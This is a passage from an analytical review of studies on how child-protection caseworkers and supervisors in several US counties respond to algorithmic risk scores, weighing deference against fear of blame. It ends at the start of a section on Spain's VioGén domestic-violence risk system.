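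Northampton's tool predicts out-of-home care within one year. *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*, from the local outlet LehighValleyNews.com, describes the tool's first public demonstration, at a county council committee. The score appeared on a dial like a speedometer, coloured from light blue to bright red. "Very low" meant roughly a 1% chance of out-of-home care, and "very high" meant 38%.

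Those percentages are a good reason to react more to high scores than to low ones. If a supervisor puts a child's chance of placement at 5% and gives equal weight to the score's percentage, a very low score reduces the estimate by 2 percentage points, to 3%, while a very high one raises it by 16.5 points, to 21.5%. The Colorado scale is just as lopsided, with a predicted chance of removal below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20.

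Northampton's stronger response to high scores is therefore what belief in the tool would produce, even without any fear of blame.

### Responses to low scores

Investigations could drop after low scores either because workers defer to the scores or because they use them as cover. The evidence for such a drop in the western county is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because only about 22,800 observations included the details needed to estimate the effect of access to the scores.

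A more serious weakness is that nobody can check whether the gap between morning and afternoon sessions existed before the tool's launch in December 2021. Haim and Vaithianathan describe their design as differences-in-differences, which would compare that gap before and after the launch. But they acknowledge that unreliable timestamps prevented them from telling the sessions apart throughout the period, and that this made a simple version of the design impossible. After the launch, morning teams sent 48% of reports for investigation or assessment and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what one would expect if access reduced investigations. The two sessions also handled somewhat different reports.

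The main estimates adjust for the supervisor, the date and the type of report. In the version with the most adjustments, access lowered the investigation rate by 3.7 percentage points for very-low-risk reports and raised it by 4.8 points for high-risk reports and 1.6 points for very-high-risk ones. The 3.7-point fall could easily be due to chance, but the 8.5-point difference between the very-low-risk and high-risk effects is unlikely to be. These appendix figures do not fit well with the paper's summary that effects did not extend to higher-risk referrals. If anything, teams seem to have responded at both ends of the scale.

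In a separate comparison of 6,845 observations, teams investigated low-risk and medium-risk reports about 9 percentage points less often when they consulted the score than when they didn't. The rate for very-high-risk reports differed little. This result is closer to the paper's summary. But supervisors chose when to consult the score, and they may have done so more often for reports they already had doubts about.

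The colours may have affected decisions separately from the predicted risk. Teams investigated and chose the formal track more often just above the line between "high" (orange) and "very high" (red) than just below it, although families on either side had almost the same predicted risk. Staff may have read red as a recommendation, even though the agency had deliberately not attached one. However, the jump at red could be due to chance, because crossing from "very low" to "low" reduced investigations for no obvious reason, and the other two lines made no difference.

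The effect of access to the score faded even as teams consulted it more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have absorbed the tool's predictions into their own judgement or learned to disregard them, or that the predictions became less accurate. As in Kentucky, the wish to avoid blame does not explain the fading well.

One result from Colorado suggests that teams responded to low scores. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores about 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores, but with the tool the rates were about the same. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Teams may have realised that these families were less risky than they had assumed, or a low score may have made it easier to defend not investigating them. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that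 the Northampton score widened racial disparities.

### Using outcomes to judge restrictions

Outcome data can help distinguish good targeting from needless restriction, particularly in a randomised trial. Suppose staff handle 100 families with a score and 100 without, and that in each group 23 children will come to harm unless someone investigates. Without the score, staff investigate 30 families, reaching nine of those 23 children and missing the other 14. With the score, they miss 10.

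They might have achieved this by still investigating 30 families but choosing them better. In that case, 13 investigations are justified and 17 are needless, down from 21. Or they might have investigated 20 more families, in which case 13 of the 50 investigations are justified and 37 are needless.

In a real trial nobody knows the number 23 but, as in the Dane County trial, it should be about the same in both groups, so it drops out of the comparison:

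change in needless restrictions = change in restrictions + change in missed harm.

Better choices give 0 − 4 = −4, and investigating 20 more families gives 20 − 4 = +16. Missed harm falls by the same amount in both cases, so a researcher who measured only that could not tell them apart. Counting only investigations would not show that the extra 20 had protected anyone.

Sparing four children harm may be worth sixteen needless investigations. The gain and the loss are equal if missed harm is four times as bad as a needless investigation, and the extra caution is justified if missed harm is worse than that.

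Outcomes are less useful for identifying motives. A supervisor might think a high-scoring family is safe and intervene only because they fear an inquiry. If the score was right, that defensive decision would still prevent harm and look like good targeting in the data.

### Missed harm in Colorado

The number of investigations in Colorado did not change, so a fall in missed harm would mean teams chose better which cases to investigate. Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. They counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including avoidable emergency visits and visits for injuries or drug exposure.

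Injury admissions fell from about 0.17 per child to 0.13 (p = 0.068). If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. All six measures fell, but none of the six declines was significant at the usual 5% level. An index combining the measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was significant (p = 0.046), but the researchers had not specified the index in advance. The evidence that the tool reduced harm is encouraging but not conclusive.

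Among children whose reports the teams initially closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the tool, though this result again narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. This comparison is the most useful because the agency had not investigated these reports, so the difference should come from which ones the teams closed.

About 70% of children were in this group. For the averages to balance, the 30% whom the agency investigated must have been about 0.14 standard deviations riskier than the children investigated without the tool. Harm across the whole sample still fell, which suggests that investigating the riskier children protected some of them. Investigators, who did not normally know the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool.

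The change was largest among children with a score of 20. Without the tool, children whose reports the teams closed later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the figure was 0.1 above average (p = 0.070 for the difference). Teams investigated about as many of these children with the tool as without it, but chose different ones. Investigation rates alone would have suggested that the teams ignored high scores.

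A rule that forced teams to investigate every child with a very high score would probably have added little. When teams had the tool, the high-scoring children they did not investigate were at roughly average risk of harm, so many of the extra investigations would have been unnecessary.

An earlier draft of the study reported that access to the tool shifted investigations slightly away from high-scoring children (p = 0.098). Grimon and Mills traced this result to 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that did not consult the tool. The shift does not appear in the current version, which excludes those children.

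### Attention to other information

Teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring families, but Grimon and Mills think the score improved decisions by changing what the teams paid attention to. In a typical meeting, one person searches the records while another types notes. The score condensed a family's history into a number, which may have left the team freer to think about the new report.

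For example, a child might score 18 because of a series of reports about the father several years ago. A team that sees the score could ask whether he still lives in the house and who has custody now. They might close the report if he has moved away and the new complaint is minor, or investigate if he has just moved back in. The score is 18 in both cases, so a chart of investigation rates against scores would not show that the score had helped.

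The teams' notes give this idea some support. When teams had the tool, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about timing or history, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). Discussions did not become noticeably longer. The benefit was also concentrated in difficult cases. Harm fell by about 0.10 standard deviations where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", and hardly changed elsewhere.

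Teams would then be changing their estimates because of facts they had noticed, not because the score was high or low, so this would be neither deference nor defensive caution. The simple threshold model omits this possibility because it treats the score as a number to average with one's own estimate.

However, the text evidence is only suggestive. The researchers updated the trial's entry on the AEA RCT Registry in September 2022, before they received the notes. In it, they expressed particular interest in words about the severity of the current allegation, such as signs of injury. The entry does not mention the word groups about family structure and time, so the researchers may have chosen those later.

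It is also unclear whether the score had to be accurate. Seeing any number might have reminded teams to consider the family's history. Opening the tool was probably not enough. For 11% of the children assigned to the tool, teams tried to see a score during an outage, and those children did no better than the control group. But no team in the trial saw a meaningless score, which would have been a better test.

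### Weaker outcome measures

In Northampton, access to the score led to more placements and services for the highest-risk children and reduced later maltreatment referrals. This is evidence that at least some of the added intervention was useful, but it does not show that most of it was. Needlessly taking a child into care does far more damage than a needless visit, so whether the added intervention did more good than harm depends on how many placements it took to prevent each case of maltreatment.

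Later referrals are an imperfect measure of maltreatment. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents a neighbour might have reported, so placement can reduce referrals even when the parents would have done no harm. Services may increase referrals by bringing in more professionals who must report what they see. In the Colorado trial, re-referrals fell by only about 5%, which could easily be due to chance, while the hospital measures improved more clearly. Re-referrals from the police fell by 12.5% and those from education staff rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant.

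Foster placement is an even worse measure because it is what the score predicts. If supervisors place more children because their scores are high, the tool will seem more accurate whether or not those children were in danger. The same problem affects Haim and Vaithianathan's finding that the western county's score predicted removals better than the teams' screening decisions did. The model was trained to predict removals, whereas the teams were deciding whether the current report justified a visit.

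The western study's other results are mixed. In one comparison, 56% of children whose teams had consulted the score had another referral within two years, compared with 51% of other children. In a larger set of 40,213 observations, the rate of later referrals was 3.2 percentage points lower when teams had consulted the score. Removals within 75 days were more common when teams had consulted it (0.36% against 0.13%). Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that this may reflect better targeting of the most serious cases, but teams may have consulted the score more often when a case looked serious.

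### Why the counties may have differed

The stage of the decision probably explains part of the difference. The Colorado and western teams were deciding whether to send someone to a family's home, a choice that depends heavily on what the caller has just described. The Northampton results concern placements and services, which come later and are closer to what the score predicts.

The stage at which staff see a score can also prevent low scores from changing decisions. When Northampton officials demonstrated their tool, front-line screeners did not see the score. Supervisors used it to check reports that a screener had already proposed to close, and could close those scoring from 1 to 8 without reading the file. A low score therefore saved work but could not make the decision more lenient, whereas a high score could lead the supervisor to reconsider. Even if supervisors trusted low scores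 completely, only high ones would change their decisions. In the randomised evaluation, supervisors also had the ordinary case records, so this arrangement may not explain its results.

Limited capacity also matters, because an agency that cannot visit more families has to give up another investigation for every extra one of a high-scoring child. Another visit may also achieve little for families the agency already knows. In Colorado, 30% of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year, and many high-scoring children had open cases. Western teams without access to the score investigated very-high-risk reports about 12 percentage points less often than very-low-risk ones. When they acted on very-high-risk reports, they more often chose the formal track.

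In Allegheny County, the highest scores lead to investigation by default, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, from the county's Department of Human Services, reports more investigations of high-risk referrals and fewer of low-risk ones. By contrast, neither the Colorado nor the western agency told staff what to do about a given score. Teams in Douglas County, Colorado, noticed very high and very low scores but rarely changed their decisions because of them, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026).

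Teams can still be blamed for contradicting a score when its use is voluntary. Teams in the Colorado trial wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of cases where it was available, so an inquiry into a child's death could have found a score of 20 beside a decision to close the report. If the teams had strongly feared this, they would probably have investigated more high-scoring children when they had the tool than when they didn't. The fact that they did not is fairly good evidence against a strong fear of contradicting the score, although limited capacity may have held them back.

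Deciding as a team may have made that fear easier to bear. About five people had to agree on each decision in Colorado, so no one person was responsible for it. A Northampton supervisor may have been easier to single out, which could help explain the stronger response to high scores there. But team members also pool their knowledge, which gives them less reason to rely on a score. Grimon and Mills compared larger and smaller teams and could not detect a difference in how much the tool reduced harm. However, the county had not assigned team sizes at random, and nobody in the trial decided alone.

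## Recorded caseworker meetings in Douglas County

Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, introduced a risk score for child-maltreatment reports in 2019 and soon afterward filmed some of the meetings in which staff used it. Each team had to reach a decision before looking at the score, so the recordings show what staff thought without it and what they said when they saw it. In interviews, staff would have had to recall both from memory.

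### A score shown at the end

Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, describe how they built the tool. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the chance of being removed from home within two years. Its model uses 460 items, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection and its use of public benefits. It does not use the parents' criminal records or the details of what the caller has just alleged.

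As in Allegheny County, the score is a rank. Each step covers a twentieth of the reports in the greater Denver area, and the risk rises steeply towards the top. Children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, while those scoring 20 had a 35% chance. A child scoring 8 therefore has less than a seventh of the risk of a child scoring 20, even though 8 is two-fifths of 20.

The developers had applied the model to reports from 2016 and early 2017, before staff had any scores. Staff had investigated 46% of the children who would have scored 1, and only 0.3% of those children went into care within two years. They had closed the reports of over 40% of the children who would have scored 20. Of those children, 27% were reported again and went into care within two years.

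A team of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers goes through the family's history and the new report, discusses them and decides whether to investigate before seeing the score. The team then opens the score and makes a final decision. During a four-week pilot the county tried showing the score first, which could save time and reduce confirmation bias. But this raised a concern that teams would see a high score and investigate "without any further thought", so the county put the score last. This order makes any change of mind easy to spot, but probably also less likely, because people who have just agreed on a decision in front of colleagues have a reason to defend it.

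Under the county's plan, managers would review high-scoring reports when a team wanted to close them. The county would only look back periodically at low-scoring reports that a team had investigated.

### The transcripts

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2026) studied 41 of these meetings. The county had filmed 52, but 11 recordings did not save properly. The transcripts cover 207 reports, about five per meeting, and teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each.

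Research assistants timed each stage of the discussion. The researchers then sorted the caseworkers' remarks into themes that they developed as they read. They did this twice, independently, and used memos to resolve disagreements. The themes cover how useful people found the score and what they thought was wrong with it. No theme separates belief in the score from fear of contradicting it, so the quotations are the best evidence for telling the two apart.

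The researchers also tested whether teams investigated high-scoring reports more often than low-scoring ones, and found no significant association (β = −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). The article does not specify how many reports this regression includes or whether teams saw a score for all of them. Only some of the 207 reports went to teams with access to the tool, and some that arrived after 5 pm had no score. If the regression includes decisions made without seeing a score, it is poor evidence of how people respond to scores.

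The result is also imprecise. The coefficient is the change in the log-odds of investigation for each extra point, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06. The odds of investigation at a score of 20 could therefore be anywhere from a sixth of the odds at a score of 1 to three times those odds. If teams investigated half of the reports scoring 1, they could have investigated anywhere from 13% to 75% of those scoring 20. Before the tool, the rate rose from 46% at the lowest scores to just under 60% at the highest, and a gap of that size is well within the range. Wildeman and colleagues treat the regression as confirming that scores rarely changed decisions, but the conversations are much better evidence of this.

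### How teams talked about scores

When a score matched their decision, teams accepted it at once. Someone would remark that it "makes sense" or "sounds about right", and they went on to the next report. The researchers never saw a team question a score it agreed with. One caseworker said that "if your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite", then "you're good". The caseworker may have felt surer of being right, or may have felt protected from objections, which a matching score can do without changing any decision.

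Scores near the middle of the scale frustrated people. One team could not tell whether a complicated report justified an investigation, so they looked up the score and found an 8, which they said was "probably about how we're feeling". Someone else called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the chance of removal for each score, which was less than one in twenty for an 8, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. The team seems to have mistaken a fairly low risk for an even chance, although the percentage alone would not have been enough to decide whether to investigate, because a family may need a visit even if removal is unlikely.

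Scores that contradicted the team's decision led to the most discussion, nearly all of it about the tool's faults. Caseworkers said the tool gave too much weight to old reports or to a parent's drinking. In one case they thought it had counted allegations against a biological parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. They closed four reports partly because the families already had a social worker or a referral to a substance-abuse counsellor.

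Much of this criticism was reasonable, since the model did not use the allegation itself. Other explanations were guesses; for example, staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model contained no such records. Teams also looked for mistakes in the score much more readily than in their own decisions. One caseworker said "I'm surprised by the score", but "it doesn't really actually change my mind".

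Teams closed two reports despite a score of 19. In one, the team argued that the family's problems, including a parent's substance use, were "from the past" and that the agency had already investigated them. In the other, which concerned suspected neglect, a caseworker had heard nothing to suggest the boy was malnourished, and noted that he had soap to wash with and "eventually made it home from school that day".

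People who were very afraid of contradicting a high score would avoid such closures. But a team that can point to an earlier investigation can defend its decision in any inquiry, so the first closure might not have felt dangerous. The remark about soap in the second case would sound terrible after a tragedy, so that closure is better evidence that a team disbelieved a 19 and was willing to act on that disbelief.

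### The two reversals

A score changed the final decision in only two of the recorded discussions. In both, the team had decided to close the report, saw a high score and then chose to act.

The first report alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial information. After the team saw a score of 16, one caseworker admitted to being "on the fence" because of the child's lacerations. A colleague suggested the cuts could be from scratching, and the first caseworker replied that "they can't rule it out".

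These remarks are all about the injury, which the model did not take into account. The caseworker may have sensibly deferred to the score, reasoning that an ambiguous wound is more likely to mean abuse in a family with a troubled record. Or the score of 16 may have led the team to look again at evidence it had passed over, as Grimon and Mills think happened in their trial. But "can't rule it out" is a weaker claim than "this is probably abuse". Accepting it as grounds to investigate lowers the threshold, and people might do that out of concern for the child or because they imagine a later inquiry into their decision.

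The second report alleged sexual abuse. The team had closed it because the child already had another open referral. When the score turned out to be 20, a caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable" and thought somebody needed to talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral about the new concerns and proposed a single investigation.

The discomfort could have been about the child's safety or about having closed a report with the highest possible score. Wanting somebody to talk to the family suggests concern for the child, but the message also left a record that the team had passed the warning on. Acting took very little effort because colleagues already had a referral about the child to review, so even a slight worry of either kind could have prompted it.

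Caseworkers spoke most plainly about their own exposure when they worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision to close a report "because of the score". That discussion apparently did not end in a reversal. Their worry was about the reviewer's response rather than the child's safety, and it was realistic, since the county planned to review such closures. Being overruled may be embarrassing, but it is different from being blamed for an injured child, because someone more senior has taken over the decision. A team that expects a second review could even feel safer closing a report.

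Two reversals are too few to show that teams rely more on high scores than on low ones. If changes in either direction were equally likely, both would be towards intervention a quarter of the time. Still, no team dropped an investigation in response to a low score. Teams probably had more opportunities to make that change, because the county had historically investigated 60–70% of reports, including many with very low scores.

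Caution is only one possible reason for that. Staff understood that a low score often meant only that the family had no history, so it could do little to offset a worrying allegation. High scores were more informative. In the developers' data from the Denver area, children who had at some point scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as other children to have a later case involving a death or near-death. Reconsidering a closure after seeing a score of 16 or 20 could therefore be a reasonable response to the information.

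### The randomised trial

The recordings were part of a larger trial. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid* describes it as a year-long trial that began in February 2019. Each morning an administrator used an online randomiser to choose which teams would see scores. The other teams worked as usual.

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the results in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). Wildeman and colleagues summarize them as showing that teams with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. They describe these teams as "no less likely to screen out" low-risk reports, which literally means only that closures did not fall. The contrast with high-risk reports suggests that closures did not rise either.

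Wildeman and colleagues call this suggestive evidence of risk aversion, possibly due to greater concern about missed harm. This risk aversion could be justified caution as easily as defensive caution. Belief in the scores could also produce the same pattern, as in Northampton County.

According to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) on a 2023 version of the trial, staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources, and the tool cut the time spent on each report by about 5%. People who treat the score as information would be expected to rely on it less when they have better evidence. But better evidence also makes it easier to defend a decision that goes against the score, so this does not rule out fear.

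The trial's design made small effects hard to detect. Decisions that one team makes in the same morning reflect that team's habits, so 100 of them give researchers less information than 100 independent decisions would. The county ran only two or three teams each morning and drew them from about 30 front-line staff and 10 supervisors and managers, so many of the same people must have worked with scores on some days and without them on others. If seeing scores led them to pay more attention to a family's history, they would have carried that habit into the meetings without scores, making decisions with and without scores more alike.

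High scores were also relatively scarce, because the cut-offs came from the whole Denver area and families in Douglas County are typically at lower risk. A slight increase in investigations of high-risk reports is therefore based on a small part of the trial. Low scores were more common, so small numbers are a less convincing explanation for the lack of a clear effect on low-scoring reports.

### Talking on camera

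The caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings. When one asked whether the meeting was part of the research, another answered, "Yes, this is why they're watching us". Wildeman and colleagues consider self-censorship unlikely, because staff did not know the research questions and chatted about their personal interests between difficult cases. But talking about a hobby on camera is much easier than admitting to having investigated a family to protect oneself. Caseworkers might have kept that motive to themselves even without a camera, because a supervisor was in the room.

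Filming could also have affected the decisions themselves. Some people may have become more reluctant to close a high-scoring report, or more careful to give reasons for closing it. Others may have wanted to look independent of the risk score, like the participants in Almog's experiment who took less advice when they expected a reviewer to watch.

The researchers told speakers apart by details such as clothing and could not follow anyone from one meeting to the next, so the same unusually cautious caseworker could have prompted both reversals. The meetings also took place early in the tool's use, when some staff admitted they had not read the training materials, so later teams may have responded differently.

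Comparing teams with and without scores would make better use of the transcripts. Both handled families with long histories and worked under supervisors. If teams that saw a high score mentioned supervisors and reviews more often than teams without scores did in similar cases, but were no more likely to describe the child as in danger, that would suggest the score had added to their fear of blame without changing their estimate of the risk. Outside researchers cannot make this comparison, because the agreement with the county forbids sharing the transcripts and requires that they eventually be destroyed. Wildeman and colleagues have published only their analysis code and the documents describing how they coded the remarks.

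## Wrongly computed scores in Allegheny County

In the early years of Allegheny County's risk tool, a software fault gave hotline workers many wrong scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that workers did not know about it. The workers could still look up the correct records in the county's databases.

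A family with a high score usually has a troubling record too, so it is hard to tell which prompted an investigation. The fault changed the score workers saw but not the record. Workers who deferred blindly to the score, or who feared contradicting a high one, would still have followed a wrong score, whereas those who weighed the evidence would have followed it less.

### How the scores went wrong

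De-Arteaga and colleagues found that some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so the models could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. That would usually lower the score, although a missing item could raise it if the models treated that item as a sign of lower risk. Some smaller errors arose because people's roles changed after the call, for example when the agency identified a different perpetrator.

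The researchers had both the score each worker saw and the score the models later produced from corrected data. The later version of the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues covers 10,946 reports, up to December 2017, that workers were free to close or investigate. The displayed score was too low for 53%, too high for 24% and correct for 22%, though most errors were small. The "mandatory screen-in" label was missing from 69% of the reports that should have had it, and it appeared wrongly on 41 others.

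### Scores that were too low or too high

When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of reports whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If workers had blindly followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been equal. When the displayed score was too high, workers investigated less often only in the highest score band.

Cheng and Chouldechova repeated this comparison with 14,475 reports, adjusting for the allegations, the family and the supervisor. The later version of De-Arteaga and colleagues' study instead compares reports with the same correct score.

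| Reports compared | What blind following predicts | Displayed score too low | Displayed score too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same displayed score | The same investigation rate as for correct scores | 12 percentage points more investigations | 4 percentage points fewer |
| Same correct score | Fewer investigations if too low, more if too high | Odds of investigation 70% higher | Odds of investigation 19% higher |

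The fault probably did not affect families at random, and those it made look safer were probably riskier than even their correct scores indicated. That would explain why workers investigated them more, which a falsely low score is unlikely to have caused. When workers investigated these families, the odds that the county then offered services or reopened an old case were 2.8 times as high as for similar families with correct scores. Investigators do not see the score, so they cannot have been reacting to it. Hotline workers were evidently picking out families who needed attention despite their low scores.

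But the extra risk could also hide some deference. Suppose workers investigated 60% of these families after seeing scores that were too low, but would have investigated 70% if they had seen the correct scores. If they investigated 50% of safer families with the same correct scores, they would seem entirely uninfluenced by the errors, even though the low scores had changed one decision in ten. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that their analysis of decisions can show that workers did not follow scores indiscriminately, but cannot by itself establish automation bias.

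Workers did not have to notice an error to avoid it, since someone who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. But workers did not ignore the tool altogether. After its introduction, the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for reports that qualified for the mandatory label and fell from 61% to 49% for the others.

### Why the direction of the error mattered

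Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may have found it easier to spot scores that were too low, or may have wanted to avoid missing harm. A score of 5 beside a long list of earlier reports looks wrong, but a score of 17 beside a thin file might reflect something the worker has not found, so it can be reasonable to trust it. Both comparisons count a one-point error the same as a ten-point error, so larger errors on the low side could explain part of the difference.

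A preference for avoiding missed harm could be justified or defensive. Much of what happened is what we would expect if workers feared blame, because a low score would be a weak defense for closing a report when the file was full of warnings. In the highest band, workers were more willing to contradict scores that were too high, which is evidence against blind obedience. But they may have done so only when they could have used the file to defend their decision in an inquiry.

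The 41 reports with a wrong mandatory label come closer to a test of overreliance, but there are too few of them to support firm conclusions. In the original study, workers investigated 57% of the cases that wrongly carried the label, 66% of all cases that carried it, and about 45% of cases overall. The lower rate for wrong labels suggests that workers corrected some of the errors, but it was still higher than the overall rate, so even a wrong label may have pushed some decisions towards investigation.

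The later version supports this second reading. When the label was wrong and the score too high, the odds of investigation were about two and a half times those for similar reports without errors (p = 0.02, above the study's stricter threshold of 0.01). These investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this a slight tendency towards automation bias. Workers may also have investigated to avoid asking a supervisor for approval.

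When a report qualified for the label, workers were about as likely to investigate it without the label as with it, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. They may have learned from using the tool to pay more attention to family history in general.

### Defaults for high and low scores

The county was still using the tool in April 2024, when a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the tool's rules. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects investigation by default. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the software selects closure by default. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do.

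These rules can produce asymmetric reliance even if workers are unbiased. In a hypothetical example, 100 reports score 18 to 20, and all involve a child under 16. Another 100 score 1 to 12, and 60 of those involve a child under seven. The other 40 qualify for default closure. Without defaults, workers would investigate half of each group, including half of those 40. The example also assumes that workers who disagree with a default give way half the time, because overriding it takes effort.

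In the high-scoring group, workers want to close 50 reports but give way on 25, so investigations rise from 50 to 75. In the low-scoring group, they want to investigate 20 of the 40 reports that default to closure but give way on 10, so investigations fall from 50 to 40. High scores therefore change 25 decisions and low scores change 10, although workers give no weight to the scores themselves. The rule in force during the fault required approval only for closing high-scoring reports. Under that rule, the same habits would have changed 25 decisions in the high-scoring group and none in the low-scoring group. Any extra caution here comes from the county's policy, and it may be justified, since young children are easier to injure and less able to ask for help.

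Workers' earlier habits could also have made low scores less influential. Before the tool was introduced, investigation rates rose with the score a report would have received, but only at the lower end of the scale. Workers could apparently tell very safe families from fairly safe ones but were poor at distinguishing between riskier families. They would therefore have learned little from a low score and more from a high one.

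### Pressure to agree with the tool

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine of the county's hotline workers and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). By then the tool was about five years old. Workers described checking scores against information unavailable to the models. In one case, a father's record seemed to have raised the score, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, parents in a dispute had repeatedly reported each other.

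Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the same hotline and found that workers also relied on the whole case. They calculated that following the tool automatically would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between investigation rates for Black and white children, whereas the gap in workers' actual decisions was 9 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared reports involving a Black child with all others and found a 9-point gap both before and after the tool's introduction. Workers seem to have kept using their own judgement rather than learning to correct the tool's disparities.

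Some of them nevertheless felt pressure to agree with it. An analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but workers believed they had made too many in some months. A supervisor described reports that scored high because of a family's past, even though the new allegation was minor and raised no safety concerns. The supervisor would talk these through with the hotline worker, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some workers and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with the score against their best judgement.

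This is defensive caution in the strict sense, and a clearer admission of it than the judges and pretrial officers gave in their interviews. However, the supervisor feared being accused of disobedience, which could happen even if no child was ever hurt. Moving liability for bad outcomes to the agency would not address that fear, but changing what is counted at the monthly meetings might.

To override the protocol, workers also had to write an explanation, which the tool's designers had intended to prompt reflection. Workers found this tedious and suspected that nobody used what they wrote. When they did get replies, some felt they were being told why the score was right, and a few stopped sending comments. Workers also felt pressure to close reports without an investigation, because the caseworkers who investigated complained about unnecessary cases. One supervisor closed a report with a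 score of 13 partly to spare them the work.

One worker said that a score had never changed their recommendation. While being observed, the same worker switched from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was too low to trigger the mandatory rule, so the worker had either misunderstood the rule or felt bound by something less formal. Other remarks sound like ordinary deference. For example, a supervisor said that when a report was "iffy" and the score was high, it seemed clear that someone should investigate.

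The study cannot establish how common these motives were among the county's staff. It did find that workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had, partly because they had grown used to it and partly because they thought management disliked disagreement. Workers may therefore not handle wrong scores today as they did in 2016 and 2017.

### Newer and more experienced workers

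Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior workers, who had done the job before the tool existed, with 16 who started afterwards. In similar cases, the investigation rate rose with each extra point on the displayed score, by about 0.8 percentage points for senior workers and 1.1 for newer ones. Between scores of 1 and 20, that is a rise of about 15 percentage points for senior workers and 21 for newer ones.

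Newer workers investigated less often than their senior colleagues at every score. The estimated gap was almost 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and about 4 at 20. If newer workers had been more afraid of contradicting high scores, they might have investigated high-scoring reports more often than senior workers did. Their steeper response to the score came with a greater willingness to close low-scoring reports. They may have trusted low scores more because they had less experience to set against them, or they may have valued the protection from blame that a low score offered. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to senior staff, which could account for some of the difference in investigation rates.

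The study found no difference in how easily wrong scores misled newer and more experienced workers, although newer workers should have been easier to mislead if they relied more on the displayed score. Among reports without the mandatory label, both groups investigated about 14 or 15 percentage points more often when the score was too low than when it was correct. The difference in reliance may be too small to detect this way. It is 0.3 percentage points in the investigation rate per point of score, so a five-point error would separate the two groups by only 1.5 percentage points.

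### When workers can change the score

Stricter rules can lead workers to alter the score instead of overriding it. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes Emily Bosk and Megan Feely's study of two states that used the same kind of risk assessment. Caseworkers complete a checklist on topics such as earlier neglect allegations and a parent's drug use and mental health, and the answers place the family in one of four risk categories. The assessment's developers intended it to support professional judgement but gave no guidance on how to combine the two.

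In one state the legislature had made the assessment compulsory, and the agency used it in place of judgement. Some workers there raised or lowered scores to get the outcome they thought right. In the other state, workers completed the form but mostly decided by using their own judgement and talking to supervisors. They had little reason to manipulate a score that hardly mattered, but their decisions lacked the consistency the assessment was supposed to bring.

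Workers who lower a score by changing answers on the form are acting on their own view of the family, not simply giving in to fear of a high score. The altered form then protects them, because anyone who reviews the case will find a low score and a matching decision. These workers would appear fully compliant in the agency's data, so override rates are least informative where the rules are strictest and workers supply the answers themselves.

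Allegheny County's tool is harder to manipulate because it takes most of its data directly from county records. The county also told workers little about how the model worked, partly to stop them from gaming it. Workers experimented anyway, for example by running the score with and without a particular relative. One worker was wary of entering too many allegations because they might raise the score unfairly.

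## Police risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police enter the case in VioGén, a system that rates her risk of another assault. Officers may raise the computed level but not lower it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, cites a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona in which officers kept the computed level in 95% of cases. Most levels are low, so officers must usually have accepted low ones, even though a mistake could lead to a woman's death. If they had cared only about avoiding blame for missed harm, they would probably have raised the level in many more cases.

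### The form and the four levels

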